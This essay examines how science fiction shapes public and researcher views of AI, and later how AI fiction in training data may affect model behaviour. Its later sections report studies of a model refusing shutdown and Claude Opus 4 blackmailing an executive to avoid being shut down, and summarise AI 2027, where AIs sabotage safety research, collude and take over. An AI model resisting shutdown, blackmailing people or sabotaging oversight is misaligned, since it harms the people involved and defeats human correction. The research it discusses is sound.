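The students were between 19 and 23. The researchers excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad and a good long-term future involving robots and AI, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The separation matters because someone can describe a robot war in detail and still think it is nonsense.

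The students found bad futures easy to describe. One described a world in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another said only "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students shortened their answers this way, trusting the interviewer to know the film. One worried that people would sit at home all day with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*.

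The good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others imagined robots that washed the dishes, or a house that responded to spoken orders. By far the most common theme was machines that save people effort. Some students did describe a good future in detail, but they rarely got it from science fiction. The few works they mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, which are odd choices for a good future. In *Elysium*, machines that can cure any disease are on a space station for the rich, while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth. Students sometimes borrowed the pleasant part of a film from before the trouble starts.

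Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". People find bad AI futures easier to imagine and fill in with details than good ones. The researchers attribute this to popular culture, especially science fiction, which supplies more ready-made bad futures than good ones. More than half of the students agreed the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good one was, and some of them may have been expressing a wish. One young man said he found it easier partly because he wanted it to happen.

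### Using a film without believing it

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, including some who had never watched the films they mentioned. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another avoided science fiction altogether and knew about machine takeovers from friends and internet jokes.

Only eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by the genre may still draw on it. But their figures imply that 43 of the other 52 students (83%) brought it up too, so the students who denied any influence used science fiction about as often as those who admitted it. Either the eight were wrong about themselves, or mentioning a film is a poor sign of having been influenced by it. The second explanation is quite possible,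 because participants in Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups used Frankenstein to support opposite opinions, and asking people to describe a terrible future with robots is very likely to make them think of films.

Most students did not expect the films to come true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, but the typical view was that it greatly exaggerates something real. Students usually placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this "temporal distancing" and point out that it lets people accept that a danger is possible without feeling they have to act now.

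A few students became more favourable to AI because they found the films unfairly negative. The researchers call this a boomerang effect. It would help explain why surveys find so little overall effect on viewers, since those who react against a film offset those it frightens. The researchers also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. Disarmament organisations feared this when scientists first asked them to campaign against autonomous weapons.

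### Do the films cause the gap?

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that 60 students in one capital city can't represent Hungarians, let alone everyone else. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than their parents, and have probably seen more dystopias. The location may matter less than it seems, because the students mentioned only Western films and no Hungarian science fiction.

A bigger problem is that the students described only the future of AI. Suppose the interviewers had also asked them for the best and worst futures of Budapest, and they had described a flood in vivid detail but said only something vague about parks. It would then be hard to blame *The Terminator* for the similar difference in their answers about AI. One thing going wrong is enough for a disaster, whereas a good future needs many things to go right for people who want different things. That could make bad futures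 easier to describe even for people who have never seen a film. Film-makers face the same difficulty, so bad futures may be more common in films for the same reason that they were more common in the interviews.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Vicsek and Pinter compared students' statements about which future was easier to describe with how fully and vividly the students described each one. They give no measurements of vividness, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement. Someone unfamiliar with the theory could easily count the specific details in each description.

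### After people had used a chatbot

In the first set of interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, which several didn't regard as real AI. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that machines wouldn't be truly creative for a very long time, if ever. Three years later hardly anyone did, and some worried that AI was already taking over the arts. Some students thought chatbots made the films look more realistic, while others thought that using real AI had shown how exaggerated the films were.

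The two sets of interviews were with different students and were separated by three years of news coverage, so the change can't be attributed to chatbots alone. An experiment can isolate the effect of using a chatbot. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others didn't.

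People who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hope about what AI could do for society didn't change.

This fits the interviews, in which many students who had used chatbots still found it hard to imagine the future. Talking to a chatbot shows people what the chatbot is like, but very little about how they will earn a living in 2080. The match isn't exact, because a person can be very hopeful about the future with only a vague idea of it. The experiment was also fairly small. If Schmidt and colleagues had about 110 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a small change in hope.

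A larger experiment also found that using a chatbot makes people like the technology more. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had 1,041 British adults of working age do three written work tasks, such as editing a text, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT (University of St. Gallen, *Does AI change what people expect from government*). That group was no more worried about their own jobs, but was more supportive of progressive social policy. So using a tool at work can change what people want from their government, even without a story about the future.

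### The Terminator and the blue cat

People were calling for different stories about AI well before these studies. The best-known call is the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it is better evidence of what experts believe than of how stories affect audiences. The experts thought stories in the English-speaking West were too often about humanoid machines, and either too hopeful or too frightening. They worried that false fears could lead to bad regulation or stop people from adopting useful technology.

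The report also explains why these stories persist. Studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. News editors in a hurry use a stock picture, which in Britain is often the Terminator. Stories about a perfect world are dull because nothing goes wrong in them.

Japan seems to show that fiction about AI could be more positive. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the podgy blue robot cat that Japanese people most often use to represent intelligent machines. Mighty Atom, an earlier comic-book hero known in English as Astro Boy, is also a friendly robot, but Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is remote-controlled and so closer to a tool. Kanta Dihal, who worked on the Royal Society's report, says in the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that Japanese stories are much more about befriending and working with AI.

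*Doraemon* is a good counterexample to the claim that only bad futures make good plots. In a typical story, the robot cat lends a schoolboy, Nobita, a gadget from the 22nd century, and Nobita misuses it until it backfires. Because the boy causes the trouble, the robot can stay kind. But they live in an ordinary Tokyo suburb, so a reader learns what a good robot friend might be like but almost nothing about a society with advanced AI. A Budapest student who had grown up with *Doraemon* might have struggled just as much to describe a good future.

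The contrast is also less clear than the choice of characters suggests. Osamu Tezuka, who created Mighty Atom, also drew the long-running series *Phoenix*. In one volume from the late 1960s, computers that govern underground cities start a nuclear war that destroys humanity. The Royal Society treated the comparison with Japan as a subject that researchers were just beginning to study. Friendlier characters also don't prove that Japanese people are more relaxed about AI, or that the characters made them so. The eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues didn't include Japan, so it can't answer either question.

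### Boring stories or utopias

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars about which stories about AI were missing. These are the experts who thought *The Terminator* strongly influenced the public. One said the world was going through a "story crisis". Chubb and her colleagues used the phrase in their title, although they concede that "crisis" may be the wrong word for something so long-lasting. Many scholars wanted realistic stories about AI in everyday life, for example on farms, in supply chains or in postal sorting, though some admitted that these would be boring.

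Vicsek and Pinter agree that stories are missing but want more ambitious ones, which describe a better society instead of a slightly more convenient version of this one. Their interviews with students support this. The students already had a realistic, everyday picture of AI, such as robots that wash the dishes, but most couldn't describe a society that worked differently from their own. A story about a well-run sorting office wouldn't help them do that, though it might help someone judge whether the post office should buy the machines.

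Both proposals face the difficulty that people want different futures. One of the scholars, who could never learn to drive because of very poor eyesight, was looking forward to self-driving cars, but the scholar's partner hated the idea. Vicsek and Pinter warn that a future presented as good for all humanity may mostly suit wealthy people in rich countries, and that technology companies could use hopeful visions to make their own plans look better. They therefore want many competing visions, including some from people who usually have little say.

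### Contests for hopeful fiction

The Future of Life Institute, which made the frightening film *Slaughterbots*, has also paid for hopeful fiction. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risks, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She argues that people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined.

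The institute's Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to invent a plausible and positive world set in 2045. In one entry, a central AI distributes goods fairly. In another, people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts with Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises television writers. The script that won the first contest, held in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally well until a rare murder shakes the residents. The trouble comes from people, as in *Doraemon*.

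A central AI that gives everyone what they need is also a fair description of Forster's Machine before it breaks down. The entry may still be a good one, but an outline can't show whether people would want to live there. That depends on details, such as who can overrule the AI and what happens to someone who asks for a bigger bed. The best argument for these contests may be that they push writers to supply such details, which gives readers something specific to disagree about.

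There is no known study of how the entries affect readers, and probably few people have read them. A prize-winning script reaches viewers only if somebody films it. The Terminator, by contrast, was familiar even to students in Budapest who had never seen the films.

### Would better stories improve public debate?

The case for new stories is that people can't properly debate which future they want if they can picture only the ones they don't want. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) quotes a more ambitious hope, that more diverse stories will influence AI research and help prevent the futures that dystopian stories describe. Nobody has tested whether better stories lead to better debate, but there is some evidence on parts of the argument.

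The film *Robot and Frank* did give people an example of a good future. Students in the experiment by Appel and colleagues may have remembered little more from it than a robot helping an old person, but that was still an example of something good, which the Budapest students lacked. The film didn't make Appel's students detectably keener to use such a robot, so anyone who hopes that better stories will win support for AI may be disappointed.

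Advocates of hopeful fiction also cite an MIT Media Lab study, which found that people's prior beliefs about a chatbot affected how their conversation with it went. People who expected it to be manipulative could end up with a more hostile conversation. According to Scientific American, one of the researchers worries that films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* shape these expectations. They may, but the researchers influenced people's beliefs directly and didn't test the effect of a film. A conversation with a chatbot is also very different from a public debate.

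Some evidence suggests that people can debate AI sensibly without new stories. In 2016 and 2017 the Royal Society brought members of the public across the UK together with AI researchers to discuss machine learning. It reports that people in such dialogues want to know what an application is for, who benefits and why it is necessary. Most of them had presumably heard of the Terminator, and they still asked good questions. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown whether a hopeful story would have led to better questions.

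Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In a study published in 2025, Vicsek and three colleagues tried this with AI experts, who produced a detailed vision of AI closely connected with wellbeing, nature and justice. The experts knew far more about AI than the Budapest students did, and they had a method to follow, while the students had to make up a good future on the spot in an interview of an hour at most. So the students may have lacked time and practice as much as hopeful stories. Researchers could test this by giving some students a hopeful story, others a backcasting session and others neither, then having them all discuss the same decision, such as whether a hospital should let AI manage its waiting list.

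Hopeful stories can also make a debate worse. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would become "too cheap to meter", and people were still quoting this decades later as an example of hype. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought fear of nuclear power had partly helped, by making the people working on it pay more attention to safety. The workshop report concludes that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable".

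The Royal Society's press notice for that report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was less cautious. It says that popular culture must portray AI in more diverse ways "to secure public confidence" in its potential. Building confidence is a different aim from improving debate, because people who think carefully about an AI system may decide they don't want it. An organisation that mainly wanted to build confidence would have little reason to sponsor a hopeful story in which a town votes to switch its AI off.

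## What AI researchers read and what they took from it

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure and considered the interviews alongside existing evidence. They call it a pilot study, and it had few predecessors. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022) was still looking for thorough work on the relationship between AI and science fiction, though people had remarked on it for decades.

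### Six roles for literature

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that literature plays a role in research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of social futures. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of each.

A specialist in network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a novel about hackers, influenced his team's work when it came out. He said it made them think about a cooler interface but didn't give them their ideas. One interviewee named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Susan Calvin, the stories' robot psychologist.

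Shared reading also helps to unite researchers. One of the main British AI centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read both authors. Dillon warns that shared reading can also exclude people, especially if the books they are expected to know are mostly by white British and American men. When researchers talk to the public, they use films such as *The Terminator* either as examples or to explain why the films are nothing like the science.

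One researcher credited Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with helping to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Interviewees turned to science fiction to think about social futures, including Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines look after a society where nobody needs to work. Dillon's summary covers takeover stories mainly under communication, as something researchers have to deal with because the public knows them. The researchers mostly valued other kinds of books for their own thinking.

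### What twenty interviews can show

This evidence is anecdotal by the standards used in studies of film audiences, and Dillon says further research needs to test the list of roles. Twenty people in one country can't represent the field, and people who like talking about books may have been more willing to take part.

The claim about careers is probably the most important, because a person's choice of field affects decades of work. It is also hard to check by interviewing AI researchers. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard talked only to people who had entered the field, which left out readers who loved Asimov but chose other careers. A child who already likes machines is also more likely to pick up a book about robots, so that interest could explain both the reading and the career. Dillon mentions a television documentary, *How William Shatner Changed the World*, in which scientists and engineers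 talk about what drew them into their work, but its makers had little reason to include engineers whom *Star Trek* hadn't influenced. A survey could test the claim better by comparing what AI researchers read at the age of twelve with what was read by chemists who had been equally keen on science at school.

Dillon says that engineers very rarely build a device because a novelist imagined it, although popular accounts often claim this happened. Many of the examples, according to Dillon, are apocryphal or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. His fiction did inspire work on a space elevator, which would haul things into space. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design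 a pulley for one.

The papers a researcher leaves behind can be better evidence than his memories. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) compiled an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, and argues that literature influenced his life and work.

### What Minsky and Good gave to HAL

Minsky was fourteen when Asimov's *Runaround* appeared in a magazine in March 1942. A 2020 essay in the journal AI & Society, *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that afterwards "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work". He told the New York Times this fifty years later, for an article celebrating Asimov, who had just died, so he had reason to be generous. But the influence he describes is fairly specific. He says he took from the story the question of how a robot would think, and about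 what, rather than the Three Laws or a fear of robots.

By the mid-1960s he was advising Stanley Kubrick, who was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In September 1965 Kubrick sent a colleague a memo, which is printed in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*. Kubrick wanted someone to advise on dialogue and jargon with the future of computers in mind, and asked whether IBM could lend him such a person.

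In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky described his part in the film. Kubrick came to see him about computer graphics, hoping to use them for much of the film, but then decided artists could do better by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have very good voices but doubted they would understand what they were saying.

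Kubrick used only half of that answer, since HAL understands everything the crew say and can read their lips. Minsky could hardly have shaped the character much more, because Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot. Minsky told Web of Stories he knew only that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. His clearest contribution was a pair of mechanical hands for the small pod in which the astronauts leave the ship. Kubrick did describe a little of what happened in the film, and Minsky sketched the hands, he thinks on the back of an envelope. In another Web of Stories clip, he says Kubrick built exactly those hands.

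Discover magazine gives Minsky too much credit for HAL when it lists Asimov and HAL among those he influenced. Minsky himself described Asimov's influence on him, not the reverse.

The contribution of I. J. Good, a British mathematician, is even harder to find on screen. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* says that Kubrick consulted him about computing and AI, and quotes his definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". HAL runs a spaceship but never designs another computer, so the film leaves out Good's best-known idea. The novel Clarke wrote alongside the film does credit both advisers,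 Minsky and Good, with discovering how to generate neural networks automatically, in what was then the future.

### What later researchers took from HAL

Leaver, in *Early Artificial Intelligence Films*, calls HAL the most widely recognised AI in popular culture. Most people remember that it kills the crew, but some researchers used it as a yardstick for real computers. Stork, a computer scientist who knew Minsky, wrote *HAL's Legacy*, which compares the computer science in *2001: A Space Odyssey* with what engineers had achieved. Minsky made a similar comparison in a 2014 interview. According to the BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018), he thought that film-makers had anticipated AI very well. He admitted that science was still a long way from a computer like HAL (presumably he meant its intelligence, not its conduct), but blamed a shortage of money and people.

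The film had attractions besides HAL. Stephen Wolfram, who later developed the mathematical software Mathematica, says in *Learning about the Future from 2001* (Wolfram, 2018) that the film had a big effect on him when he saw it. He was excited by the atmosphere of a world full of technology, with computers driving all the bright screens. According to Minsky, artists had drawn the images on those screens by hand.

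These too are memories recalled years later by people who became successful, so they can't show how many people the film put off computing. They do show that a takeover story can leave a future researcher more enthusiastic about computers, which is the opposite of what critics of such films expect.

### Researchers as storytellers

AI researchers also write fiction. *Echoes of myth and magic* mentions that John McCarthy, who named the field, wrote a short story, *The Robot and the Baby*, about how hard it is to stop people from treating machines as human. Minsky co-wrote a thriller, *The Turing Option* (1992). Between 2010 and 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, published a very popular online novel in which Harry Potter investigates magic scientifically. The essay describes the book as a way to draw talented young people into a style of reasoning that might lead them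 to work on preventing a hostile superintelligence. It cites Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who claims that people in AI never write fiction just for fun and usually want to win converts.

That claim fits Yudkowsky's novel better than McCarthy's story, which pokes fun at a habit that AI researchers share. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who labelled part of a program "understand" and then half believed that it understood. He thought they were so sure robots were coming that they tried to hurry the robots along with "magic incantations". *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* opens with that phrase.

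The essay is mainly about religious language. It finds strong similarities between how people now present the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and how believers talk about salvation. One example comes from a message board for transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits with technology. A writer there traced this hope back to the prophet Isaiah, who foretold a Jerusalem in which anyone who died at a hundred would count as a mere youth. But people have always wanted to live longer, so two groups could easily express the same hope without either borrowing it from the other. Minsky's debt to Asimov is better documented, because he named the story and said what he got from it. The essay also cautions against assuming that AI researchers, or even transhumanists, all share the same beliefs.

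It also argues that fiction changes how likely various futures seem to both researchers and the public. That is plausible, since the British survey by Cave and colleagues found that people tended to rate scenarios they had heard of as more likely. No known survey asks AI researchers the same questions and also records what they read.

### Stories as training data

AI laboratories now have another reason to pay attention to fiction, because it may affect how their models behave, regardless of what any person feels or believes. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes stories about HAL and Skynet and decades of commentary on them. When a model continues a text about "an AI assistant", it may therefore make the assistant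 act as AIs usually do in its training text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers or users want, such as deceiving them or avoiding being switched off.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training texts most affected a model's answers. When researchers asked a model to consent to being shut down, it refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the most influential passages, by this estimate, was a conversation between HAL and its designer, Dr Chandra, in Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two*. This was an early hint, based on a single answer, that HAL's story could affect what a real model says.

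Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment by training small language models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added millions of computer-written documents showing AIs in risky situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers gave each model 4,174 questions, each offering two actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

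| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly made a difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed stories about AI along with news and research, including the technical papers in which safety researchers warn about deceptive machines. The added documents also mixed science fiction with imitation news reports, textbooks and research papers. Guessing would produce 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% hardly suggests a strong leaning towards bad behaviour.

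Tice and colleagues also separately tested public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented label for a name. Both kinds of story did much worse than the documents about specific risky situations. One possible reason is that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Another is that the documents closely resembled the test.

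Further training reduced the differences between models without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout chose it only 21% of the time. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 42% of the time after further training. They can't fully explain this. They also trained each model only once, and answering a two-choice question is very different from acting autonomously.

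Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied the idea to a more realistic failure. In its tests, a model working for a fictional company reads in the company's emails that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs.

In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) consider three explanations for the model's behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, other parts of the training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, while the test gave the model an email account to work with. They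 suggest that the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

Three results support them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

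None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could correct a habit that came from somewhere else. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether removing science fiction from the training text would stop the blackmail. They also reduced misbehaviour in these tests to about zero without stories, by training the model on chats in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. That result fits their point about the gap but doesn't show where the habit came from.

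The claim grew firmer as it spread. In a post on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include much besides fiction. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), leaves out the qualifier "most likely".

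A rival explanation also draws on HAL. In *2010*, Clarke explained that HAL had contradictory orders, to be open with the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and killed them so it would no longer have to lie. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes its title from Clarke's name for this condition and suggests that language models have a similar problem. Developers reward a model both for doing what users want and for suspecting that users may have bad intentions. On this account, a model that blackmails somebody is breaking down under conflicting demands, as HAL did, rather than copying HAL.

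Anthropic's results count somewhat against explanations of this kind. If the rewards were encouraging blackmail, more of that training should have made blackmail more common, but in a scaled-down trial on a smaller model the rate fell slightly. A trial that size can't rule out a conflict in the full training of a larger model. Developers could compare the two explanations more directly by training one model without fiction about AI and another without the conflicting rewards, then running the blackmail test on both.

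## AI 2027 and the charge that AI risk is fiction taken literally

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a language model picked up bad behaviour from science fiction. In 2023 Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English in Halifax, Nova Scotia, argued that AI researchers' fear of AI wiping out humanity is unfounded and comes from reading science fiction literally. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just signed the May 2023 statement that put the risk on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war.

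### Heffernan's argument

Heffernan's history begins with Alan Turing, who mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. Butler had explained in a preface that the machine chapters were an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". He applied Darwin's theory to machines for fun, knowing the comparison didn't hold. Heffernan thinks Turing missed the joke. In 1966 I. J. Good wrote that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to keep an ultraintelligent machine under control, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

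The Extropians, who hoped technology would make them immortal, then took up the idea. They had only about 300 members in 1994, and many people thought they were a cult. Nick Bostrom broke with them, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and set up an institute at Oxford in 2005. Heffernan says that money from technology billionaires made such institutes academically respectable, while their members kept citing fiction where they should have cited evidence.

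Heffernan sets this history beside Seo-Young Chu's theory that science fiction turns figures of speech into solid objects. Chu argues that the genre represents real things that are hard to grasp, such as globalisation or financial derivatives. Heffernan thinks Chu's argument falters in a chapter on robot rights because the chapter takes a figure of speech literally, assuming that people will one day share the earth with sentient robots.

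The critic Frank Kermode used the word "myth" for a fiction that people no longer recognise as fiction, and Heffernan thinks the AI industry has made one. Her best illustration is the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). David, a robot child, hears the story of Pinocchio, insists that "stories are real" and goes looking for the fairy who will make him a boy. Meanwhile, his manufacturer keeps selling robots as the sea covers New York.

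Her argument can be set out like this:

1. The idea that machines might take over came into AI research from fiction.
2. The fiction was not a forecast about machines. Its writers used machines as figures for their own societies.
3. Nobody has since produced scientific evidence that supports the idea without the fiction.
4. So the fear of a machine takeover has no foundation.

Heffernan then explains why people hold the fear anyway. She calls it a displacement. People in the industry, she says, can't face the damage they do to society and the climate, so they imagine a machine that will treat them as they have treated nature. Chiang had offered a similar explanation, but traced the fear to ruthless companies rather than a ruined climate. Neither explanation can show that the fear is unfounded.

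The history is partly right. But in the 1951 talk, Turing first gave his own reasons, which were that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He then used Butler's *Erewhon* to describe the outcome. Good also gave a reason, his argument about an intelligence explosion. Fiction may well have suggested the question to both men, but they didn't offer it as evidence.

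The claim that the fiction was not about machines holds for Butler and for Čapek, who was horrified that people took his robots literally, but not for every writer. Heffernan herself describes Arthur C. Clarke as a technological optimist whose novel *2001* imitates a scientific style. Chu's theory that science fiction represents real things that are hard to grasp also helps Heffernan less than it seems to. A neural network whose makers can't explain its behaviour fits that description at least as well as a financial derivative does, so a fictional machine could represent a real one.

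### Where an idea comes from

The obvious reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel wasn't evidence for or against chain reactions, which experiments later showed were possible.

This reply doesn't refute Heffernan by itself. If Szilard had only ever had the novel to go on, his colleagues would have been right to ignore him, and she says AI researchers are still in that position. Her case depends on there being no other support, so she puts far too much weight on where the idea came from and far too little on the state of the evidence.

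The argument for AI risk can be stated without a story. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. The score only approximates what they want, so a model could learn to pursue something else and still score well, and developers can't reliably read its goals from its internal workings. Staying switched on and gaining more resources would help with almost any goal. A capable enough model with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and it might succeed.

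Any of those steps could be wrong. For example, models may not have goals that last beyond a single task, or developers may learn to detect bad ones. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many such objections, including that nobody can trace a clear path from present tools to the horrors of science fiction, and that today's systems are fairly simple mathematical objects trained on a lot of data. They reject these objections, sometimes too quickly. They answer the second by saying that a new discovery could suddenly allow a system to improve itself, but that possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Still, both sides are arguing about machines, so readers can judge between them without an opinion on Butler.

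### Risk writers on fictional evidence

The people Heffernan accuses have made a similar complaint. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing people mention is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He had been objecting to this for years, and LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

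Yudkowsky mainly argues that a novelist can't write "I don't know". To show this, he tries telling a story with the uncertainty left in. His hero creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody could read a whole novel like this, so an author has to choose one weapon, and readers forget that there was a choice.

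Yudkowsky thinks people treat the films as historical cases even though they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*, but people say "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they would use about a war in fourteenth-century Italy. He admits to doing the same. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was also treating the novel as evidence.

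Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a related error called "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels, they will overestimate the chance of futures that make good stories, such as a war that human heroes win against robots, and underestimate the chance of dull ones, such as everybody suddenly dying. Bostrom thinks correcting for this might raise the estimated total probability of existential disaster. That conclusion supports his own position, and he presents the bias as a supposition without citing any measurement of it.

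Heffernan and Yudkowsky both think it foolish to learn about AI from films. Heffernan believes there is nothing to fear from AI outside the fiction, while Yudkowsky believes the real danger is worse than the fictional one, because a real superintelligence wouldn't give anyone a fair fight.

These warnings show that risk writers know about the mistake. Whether they avoid it is another matter, because some of them also write stories.

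### How AI 2027 was made

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known of these stories, in April 2025. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. China steals one of its models. In 2027 the AIs become better than people at every intellectual task, and staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

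The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs run nearly everything by 2030 and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people survive. The American and Chinese systems in the race ending reach a deal at their owners' expense, much as the rival systems do in *Colossus*. The resemblance shows how hard it is to write about a takeover without repeating an old plot, though it needn't be borrowing, because two machines in that position would have obvious reasons to cooperate.

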